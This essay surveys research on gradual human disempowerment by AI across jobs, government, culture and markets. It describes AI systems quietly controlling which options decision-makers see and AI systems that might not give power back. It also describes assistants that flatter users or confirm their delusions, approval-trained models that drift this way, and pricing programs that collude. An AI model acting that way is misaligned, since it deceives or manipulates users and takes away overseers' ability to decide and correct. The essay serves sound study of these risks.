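Broad share ownership would help with this. In the worked example, if workers owned a ninth of all capital, they would receive the missing 30 without any tax, and if they owned 56 percent, they would receive the full 150. Unlike government payments, shares also usually come with votes in the company.

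But people would have to own the right assets. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Someone with all their savings in farmland would have missed the growth of the railways. AI advisers could help people invest, but not in companies that do not sell shares to the public.

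People who live on their shares also tend to fall behind those who don't need to spend. Suppose people without jobs own 56 percent of all capital, earn 10 percent a year on it and spend half of what they earn, while other owners reinvest everything. After about 52 years, the first group is 13 times as rich as it was but owns only 10 percent of the capital. It loses influence relative to the other owners even if nobody steals from it and no more people lose their jobs. Preventing this would take a continuing tax or regular new grants of shares.

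### Who would enforce ownership and taxes?

Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work needs them to be productive and reasonably cooperative. If it instead collects its revenue from AI companies and distributes the money to citizens, it needs much less from them, so they have less leverage over it. They also depend on it for their income, which gives it more leverage over them.

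Property has always depended on the state, and a government that wanted to seize people's savings could do it today. But a worker who loses her savings can earn more, and she can also strike, along with the tax officials and truck drivers whom the government needs. A person who lives entirely on dividends has nothing to fall back on if the government stops protecting that income.

Kulveit and colleagues support progressive taxes on AI revenue but expect them, like other limits on AI, to be mostly stopgaps. The more such measures cost companies, the more companies gain by getting around them. Countries that skip them may also grow faster, so people could end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies.

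The critic suggests leaving much of this work until later, arguing that the process is gradual, so people will understand it better once it has begun and will have more capable AI to help them. Waiting works well for tax rates, which a legislature can change every year, but less well for ownership, because shares in successful AI companies will become more expensive while most people have less to offer in exchange. A law that gives every citizen a stake in these companies is also easier to pass while the government still needs their work.

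### Work that stays with people

People may keep paying for human work even when a machine could do it. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, wages in their model keep growing after full automation becomes possible. In the worked example, people would have to spend 20 percent of GDP on human work to keep total wages at 60, which is a lot but only a third of labor's original share.

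Some of these jobs carry much more influence than others. A judge can rule against a company, whereas a waiter in an expensive restaurant depends on customers who may own such companies. If the demand for human service comes mostly from a few rich people, many others could have steady work but little economic influence.

Some tasks may also be too difficult for machines, and because tasks are complements, these would limit what the others can produce. Korinek and Suh show that wages can rise forever if enough hard tasks remain. With the parameter values they use, this happens as long as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than about 18 percent a year. Wages grow fastest when it shrinks by 9 percent a year, because automation then raises productivity without outpacing the supply of capital. Above 18 percent, wages fall to their lowest level and stay there.

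The 18 percent figure is not very reassuring because it assumes that capital will eventually earn 50 percent a year before wear and tear, far more than most investments earn now. If capital earned 30 percent, the limit would be 8 percent. Korinek and Suh also find that scarce minerals or land can undo the result. In a simulation where such resources receive 10 percent of output and automation is slow, wages peak after about ten years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Average wages can also hide large differences. When workers have different skills, a shrinking group of stars may earn more and more while machines devalue most other people's work.

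It is still unclear how many tasks will resist automation. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which AI models from late 2025 scored 7 on about 65 percent of tasks, but never had a better than even chance of scoring 9, the score for superior work. That suggests room for skilled people, although these models are about a year old and models improve quickly. People whose work is hard to automate may also have more influence than their numbers suggest. For example, a port's ten remaining workers can close it if it can't run without them.

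### What employers have done so far

American firms are still far from full automation. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20 and 23 percent expected to use it within six months. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The survey used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function, including marketing (Federal Reserve, 2026).

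The answer also depends on whether one counts firms or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, finds that 18 percent of firms, accounting for 32 percent of employment, used AI around the end of 2025. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. None of these figures measures how much work AI does. A firm that uses AI to write one advertisement counts the same as one that uses it to run a warehouse. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that, in a 2026 working paper, eight in ten senior executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their organizations.

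The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who used payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent.

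Young workers did worse. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Most of this gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and firms did not lay off more. The declines were largest where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

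Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and some of the differences began before ChatGPT. Their sample includes only firms that stayed in it throughout, which tend to be large, and it shows a wider gap than national surveys do. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's hiring have become more sensitive to statistical choices.

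The main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work. New employees need more supervision and learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, as The Irish Times (2026) explains, so firms with empty offices may prefer people who already know the job. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that it is too early to blame AI because the jobs most exposed to it are also the easiest to do from home. The timing supports them, since junior workers' share of new hires had already fallen by about five percentage points from its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Critics have also blamed higher interest rates, according to another Fortune article (2026).

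Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for remote work and interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they can't explain the most recent widening. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also give reasons for doubt. They found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in summer 2026, and some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available. Their result doesn't directly contradict the Stanford study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed.

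Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the jobs most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Bertheau (2026), in *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*. By contrast, in Canada the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs that AI is more likely to replace, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Employers are hiring fewer young people than they did, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

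The decline matters for influence whatever caused it. Experienced workers seem to have kept their jobs partly because they learned things in practice that nobody has written down. If firms stop hiring beginners, fewer people in 20 years will have that knowledge or be able to tell when a machine is wrong.

### Jobs without influence

Job counts don't measure how much workers can decide. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that professional and technical workers increasingly supervise AI systems instead of doing the work themselves. Some investigated problems that required real skill, while others spent their time on tedious checks of AI-written text. Managers had considerable freedom to choose which of these jobs to create, which weighs against the idea that the technology determines the result.

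A supervisor has influence only if she can recognize a mistake and has the authority to act on it. Armstrong and Shah (2026) warn that people who hand a task to AI may not retain what they need to know about it, and that AI can make poor work look impressive. One of their suggestions is that employers insert deliberate errors and reward the workers who find them. This would keep supervisors alert and show employers whether they are really supervising. The companies in their study are not a random sample, though, so it can't show how common each kind of job is.

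AI companies may be the furthest along in handing work to machines. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show who has influence over the research. Whether Claude leads a quarter of the experiments or all of them, people could choose what to study and stop projects they dislike, or they could approve whatever it proposes.

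Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring influence more directly, with statistics on the share of GDP that AI produces, separate from labor and other capital, on how many major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make, and on how much money AI systems spend without supervision. The count of decisions would be the hardest to get right, because a manager who accepts every recommendation may agree with the system or may have stopped reading, and the count would be the same either way. It would be more useful to know how often managers overrule the system, and whether the company then follows their decision.

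## Would governments and culture still answer to people?

Taxes on AI companies could fund payments to replace lost wages, but a government would continue the payments only if it had reasons to look after its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect those reasons to weaken as AI replaces taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

### What governments need from people

The sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) is the classic account of how rulers came to depend on their subjects. European rulers fought expensive wars, so they had to bargain with the people who had money and could supply soldiers. Charles I of England ruled for eleven years without Parliament, but recalled it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. Kulveit and colleagues add that modern states need educated workers and willing soldiers, which gives them a reason to open schools and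 extend political rights. They think this helps explain why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after their autocratic rulers began investing in education.

But being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to cooperate, for example by striking, leaving or hiding their income. Tilly also described states such as Russia, whose rulers had little trade to tax and forced peasants to work and fight. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no vote.

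Citizens supply the state with taxes, soldiers and police, and the judgment of the officials who apply its laws. If AI companies produced most of the taxable income, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education and health. Soldiers and police limit a government because it needs their support and their families' support, and because they can disobey. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. An armed drone would carry out such an order unless someone had designed it not to. Surveillance software could also help a government break up a protest before it grew.

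A court clerk can accept a late form from a widow, and a judge can decide that a harsh rule doesn't fit the case. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to draft and interpret more of the law, which could make it too complex for people to use without AI.

They give three reasons why governments would adopt AI anyway. Rival states will use it for defense and economic planning, it costs less than officials over the long run, and it gives rulers more control, because a machine that works as intended doesn't take bribes, build a following or object on grounds of conscience.

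The result might look like good government, with less crime and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats people as a threat to manage, and they can no longer secure even their basic freedom.

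The obvious objection is that politicians would still need votes. Retired people pay relatively little tax on work and do not serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a government that needs its citizens less would also lose less by taking away their rights. The objection therefore depends on voting rights surviving once a government can fund itself without its citizens.

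### What happened in oil states

Some governments already get their income mainly from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their people. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they don't need taxpayers, but research on the "resource curse" is more divided than they suggest in their brief discussion.

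In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He proposed three explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, so fewer people demand a say. They can also afford larger security forces. Finally, oil makes a country richer without the spread of education and skilled work that usually accompanies growth.

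Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They compared countries with their own past, in some cases as far back as 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harmful effect began only around the end of the 1970s, after governments in many producing countries had nationalized the industry. Before that, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. This reply fits the theory, because oil money can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government receives it. But if the effect began that late, there are only a few decades of evidence for it, much of it from one region.

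The evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is. If AI revenue works the same way, countries that are already democratic when it arrives have a better chance than those that are not. But Norway still taxes its people's work and needs them to run its hospitals, so it is not an example of the case Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the state no longer depends on its people at all. Even the richest oil monarchy needs human soldiers and officials, although it may hire many of them from abroad.

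Research within a single country avoids some of these problems. The economist Lucie Gadenne (2017) studied Brazilian towns that joined a program to improve tax collection. The towns spent the extra tax revenue on more and better school facilities, but equally large grants from the central government had no such effect. That supports the link between taxes and public services, at least for local governments in a democracy.

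Alaska shows how a payment that replaces wages might fare. The state pays residents an annual dividend from a fund built up with oil revenue. In 2016, when oil income had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he was allowed to. Alaskans could still vote against him, and his successor won the 2018 election after promising full dividends, but the legislature has usually paid less.

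### Three ways to lose a collective decision

People can also lose influence inside institutions that keep their formal rules. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) represents this loss using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

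Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organization RAND, describe three mechanisms. In human disenfranchisement, an institution automates decisions that people used to make. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides. In agenda control, people still make the final choice, but an AI system determines which options they see.

A board that decides by simple majority illustrates AI enfranchisement. The table counts its minimal coalitions as AI systems join five human members.

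| Members | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Coalitions made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 people, 2 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| 5 people, 4 AI systems | 5 | 126 | 1 |
| 5 people, 6 AI systems | 6 | 462 | 0 |

Once there are four AI systems, all five people still have their votes, but they can win without an AI system's support only if they all agree. These counts treat each AI system as an independent voter. If all four run on the same model and vote alike, they need just one human ally to win. Disenfranchisement, by contrast, keeps every coalition human but lets fewer people decide. If the original board loses two of its five people and adds no machines, two people are enough to win.

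Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Their model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything, so nobody outside it can affect any outcome. A human dictator would fit that description, so the end state shows only how concentrated power is. Whether people still hold that power depends on who is in the coalition.

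### Who chooses the options?

Agenda control is the least visible of these mechanisms. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara must decide whether their town will build a clinic, a school or a road. They rank the options as follows:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Clinic | School | Road |
| Middle | School | Road | Clinic |
| Worst | Road | Clinic | School |

Ana, Ben and Cara vote on two options at a time. Ana and Cara choose the clinic over the school, Ana and Ben choose the school over the road, and Ben and Cara choose the road over the clinic. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in the 18th century.

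Suppose that an AI system schedules a vote between two of the options, followed by a vote between the winner and the remaining one. If the first vote is between the school and the road, the school wins and then loses to the clinic. If it is between the clinic and the road, the road wins and then loses to the school. If it is between the clinic and the school, the clinic wins and then loses to the road. The option that the system leaves for the second vote always wins, even though all three people vote freely and the system never votes.

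Voting strategically doesn't solve the problem. Under the schedule that favors the clinic, Ben can see that if the school wins the first round, the clinic, his last choice, will win overall. He can vote for the road instead, and the road will then beat the clinic. But a system that accounts for all three voters looking ahead can still produce any result by using a different schedule.

Cycles are fairly rare in small groups. If every ranking is equally likely, three voters ranking three options produce a cycle in 1 of 18 cases. Without a cycle, one option beats each of the others, and if people vote honestly, it wins whatever order the votes are taken in. The system can still defeat it by leaving it off the list. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that people would not know about the options an AI had excluded. Human officials have always had this power over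 ministers and councils, but a council can question an official or ask a rival department for its own list. A second list is less useful if both departments use the same model.

Boudreaux suggests watching three trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. The override rate is most useful alongside an audit of the advice. If an audit finds that 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and officials overrode only ten in total, they accepted at least 40 wrong ones. But the rate doesn't measure agenda control, since a minister who picks one of three options drawn up by an AI has nothing to override. A better check for that would be how often officials chose an option that a person had added to the list.

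### Ideas and their human hosts

Culture also affects which options people consider. Kulveit and colleagues define it to include beliefs, customs, art and media. They borrow from theories of cultural evolution, in which ideas compete for people to adopt and spread them. Some ideas, such as recipes and money, spread because they are useful. Others spread by exploiting people's fears or forcing them to take part.

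Until now, even harmful ideas have needed people to hold and spread them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the 19th century but have only a few today, because they could replace members who died only with converts and adopted children. An idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them or lose out to the ideas of more successful groups. But this limit rules out only ideas so destructive that too few people remain to carry them on. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries, and ideologies have led people to commit genocide.

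AI systems can now write, recommend and translate, so an idea may spread partly because they handle it well. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Sydney did little harm, but a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behavior in a model from another company.

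Kulveit and colleagues also worry about speed. Societies slowly learn to recognize spam and propaganda, but AI could produce and test new versions faster than people learn to resist them. AI companions also offer patience and affection that many people can't easily find elsewhere. Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose communities remain marginal in the states they live in. In the worst case, networks of AI systems would keep an ideology going even if it harmed nearly everyone.

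For that to happen, machines would need to maintain ideas without people choosing what to copy, but developers currently make that choice. Companies now usually adjust their models to prevent behavior like Sydney's, but they have less reason to remove behavior that customers enjoy.

### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how AI affects its users' judgment, based on an analysis of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

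Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs before the environment, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. Losing a skill doesn't count, so a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

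Since researchers can't see a user's values in a transcript, the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that a distortion had taken effect, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| Type of distortion | Example of severe potential | Moderate or severe cases examined | Rate of severe potential | Rate of distortions that took effect |
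|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 7,200 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | 7,883 | Between the other two | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 13,172 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates of severe potential for reality and action distortion come from Anthropic's summary and BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

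The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Software conversations made up around 40 percent of the total. False beliefs more often developed when a user described a suspicion and asked for confirmation, the assistant agreed emphatically, and the user built on its answer. Assistants rarely invented the beliefs themselves. Some people sent partners or relatives messages written by the assistant, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

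In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but one possibility is that different kinds of users began to leave ratings. They also tested a preference model, which is software used in training to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness. A company that trains its assistant on approval could therefore unintentionally make it worse for users, much as El and Zou's simulated sellers became somewhat less honest.

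The rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe", and a few such errors could change a rate of 1 in 1,300 considerably. The figures for distortions that took effect are probably too low, because many people who regret a decision never go back to tell the chatbot. The study covers one company's product, and that company's employees did much of the work. It also doesn't compare the chatbot with human advisers, such as friends, who may also call someone's partner a narcissist and whose advice leads to regret at an unknown rate.

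The study also doesn't show that society as a whole is losing influence, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone before AI replaces both. If the people in those teams mostly approve what the AI writes, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

### How one loss leads to another

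States can correct markets through regulation, and public opinion can restrain states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can also spread through these connections. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes toward smoking. An AI company could likewise use the money it saves on wages to lobby against limits on automation, and then save even more.

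Using one system to repair another can also shift the burden onto the system doing the repair. Redistribution, for example, makes people more dependent on the state. If the state regulates AI-generated propaganda, it gains more power over what citizens hear about the government. Giving voters more control over the state leaves the state more exposed to whatever is shaping their opinions.

Feedback that reinforces a loss doesn't always make it run out of control. Suppose that each point of influence people lose in one system costs them another g points elsewhere, which costs them g² points after that, and so on. If g is less than 1, an initial loss of one point leads to a total loss of

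1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

The total is 2 points when g is 0.5 and 10 points when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left to lose. Kulveit and colleagues show that the connections exist, but nobody has measured how strong they are.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a workshop paper by Sahoo (2026), describes a similar spiral in which institutions spend their staff and money on visible crises, lose the experts who might have prevented the next one, and then delegate more to AI. In its simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards. These figures come from the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence about real governments. Still, the loss of experts is a plausible way for g to rise.

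The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes another way harms could build on one another. As Jedlička summarizes her account, manipulation, cyberattacks and other security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly converge and leave society less able to absorb shocks, until a chain of events leads to collapse. For example, a cyberattack on a bank might cause a panic because people who had seen too many faked videos no longer believed the central bank's reassurances. By contrast, the society that Kulveit and colleagues describe might run smoothly and grow richer while people lose their say in it.

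### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they treat people as onlookers, even though disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

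He expects AI to divide societies in a similar way. People whose jobs depend on AI companies might defend the technology, while those who have lost work or independence organize against it. Countries would also diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and traditions. He calls the possible turning point a "social singularity", a break in social life that occurs because people expect machines to surpass them. It could come before any such machine exists and might prevent anyone from building one.

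In the formula, resistance lowers g. If g is 1.2 and people manage to block half of each further loss, the effective value is 0.6, and an initial loss of one point grows to a total of only 2.5. Blocking just over a sixth of each further loss would be enough to keep the total from growing without limit, so Jedlička doesn't need to show that protesters would usually win. But if automated policing reduced the share they could block from half to a tenth, the effective value would be 1.08, and the losses would again grow without limit.

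Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to suppress revolts, and Jedlička's own examples show that resistance can fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and mill owners kept their machines. Jedlička accepts that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment might proceed for a long time before anything interrupts it. His critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that conflict would leave people with more influence.

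Jedlička cites reactance theory, which holds that people push back when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom. A layoff can provoke this reaction even if AI didn't cause it, as long as people believe it did. Agenda control may not, because people don't see the options that were left out. Boudreaux says that losing agency might even feel like "a convenience, a relief", and users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave more approval than usual to conversations that put their judgment at risk. Jedlička's argument is therefore stronger for lost jobs than for less noticeable losses in government and culture.

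### When resistance works, and when it comes too late

Jedlička documents some resistance to AI but says that current protests are too small to stop its spread. He cites the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, hunger strikes in 2025, and reports from 2026 of attempts at data poisoning, in which people publish corrupted material to damage the models that train on it.

The writers achieved the most because studios couldn't make new shows without them. After striking for nearly five months, they won a contract under which studios may not require writers to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. Hunger strikers can attract attention, but they don't withhold anything an AI company needs to operate. Data poisoning falls in between, since companies need human-written text but can filter out the poisoned text or generate their own. Withholding work would be less useful to people whose employers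 had already replaced them.

Whether peaceful protest against a government succeeds depends partly on the people the government employs. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government or end an occupation. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. One reason they gave is that large peaceful movements can persuade soldiers, police and officials to change sides. If a government automated its security forces, protesters would have fewer people to win over.

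Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to machines permanently disempowers people only when they have no realistic way to restore their influence. Boudreaux gives three reasons that could happen. AI systems that held power would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from thousands of institutions could be too expensive and complicated.

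The loss of skills could come first, because it doesn't require any AI system to hold power or refuse an order. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A pensions office could test this by turning off its AI system for a week and having staff decide the cases. If they couldn't, a law giving them the final say would be of little use until they had retrained.

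## What goes wrong when automated systems interact in markets?

Stock exchanges depend heavily on automation because much of their trading consists of programs responding to one another in fractions of a second. Markets began automating decisions decades ago, so there is a long record of how automated systems with different owners interact. Some of that record concerns multi-agent risk, the risk of harm from interactions between several AI systems, even if each is safe alone.

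### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure by whether the systems' goals agree and whether people want the systems to cooperate.

| Failure | Do the goals agree? | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Yes | Yes | Two self-driving cars try to let an ambulance through but block it |
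| Conflict | Partly | Yes | AI-run fishing fleets empty a lake they share |
| Collusion | Usually only partly | No | Two shops' pricing programs keep prices high |

To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues had two language models clear a path for emergency vehicles. Without special training, the models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, though each model was following a rule that works when everyone shares it. As an example of conflict, they cite a test in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. The test covered 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and even the most advanced ruined the resource in nearly half of the cases, much as Alexander's fish farmers ruin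 their lake.

Collusion is harmful because the systems cooperate too well. Customers benefit from a market only while sellers compete, so making AI systems more cooperative isn't enough to make them safe everywhere.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which are overlapping causes that can lead to any of these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** One system knows something another doesn't, such as the faults of a used car.
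- **Network effects:** Errors spread or grow as they pass between systems. When a language model rewrote news articles repeatedly, the share of factual questions it could answer from them fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite.
- **Selection pressures:** Training or customers' choices may favor aggressive or deceptive systems.
- **Destabilizing dynamics:** Systems that react to one another can push each other to extremes. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised a biology textbook to about $24 million.
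- **Commitment and trust:** Systems that can't make believable promises may miss good deals, while those that can't back down may carry out a threat.
- **Emergent agency:** A group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has alone.
- **Multi-agent security:** Attackers can use many systems at once, or reach one system through another.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known accident involving trading programs doesn't fit neatly into any of the three types of failure, because the programs had no shared task and no plan to cheat anyone. Hammond and colleagues attribute it to network effects and destabilizing dynamics.

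Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent almost five months investigating. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces in summary. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55 percent since early morning. The crash then developed as follows:

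1. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this time it took 20 minutes.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, probably bought the first contracts. They rarely hold many at once, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold aggressively too, and the price fell by about 3 percent.
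3. All this buying and reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. High-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The price fell by another 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds.
5. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When it resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

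The third step is positive feedback, in which the program's own sales raise trading volume and so prompt it to sell more. Suppose that each contract it sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute. The program would respond by selling another 0.09m. If m were 5, this would multiply its sales by 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. If m were above about 11, the program would keep selling faster until it ran out of contracts or something else stopped it. These values of m are invented, but they show how a modest-sounding target of 9 percent can become dangerous. The program was also designed to treat high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. This was a poor measure, because much of the volume came from traders trying to get rid of the same contracts.

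A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that paused automatically after a sudden fall so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Some firms then left the market altogether. Orders were matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 level. The Dow Jones index, which had fallen by nearly 1,000 points, closed down 348.

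People still disagree about who was to blame. The findings do not name the mutual fund company, but many people identified it as Waddell & Reed. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company replies that it was one of about 250 firms trading, that the market normally absorbs orders of that size easily, and that the price rose during part of its sale. The official timeline partly supports the last claim, since the program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices recovered. A 2017 study cited by Hammond and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others. He had spoofed on the day of the crash, though many economists doubt that his orders mattered much. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC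 commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". That seems right to me, because a different order could have started the same feedback in so thin a market.

### Circuit breakers

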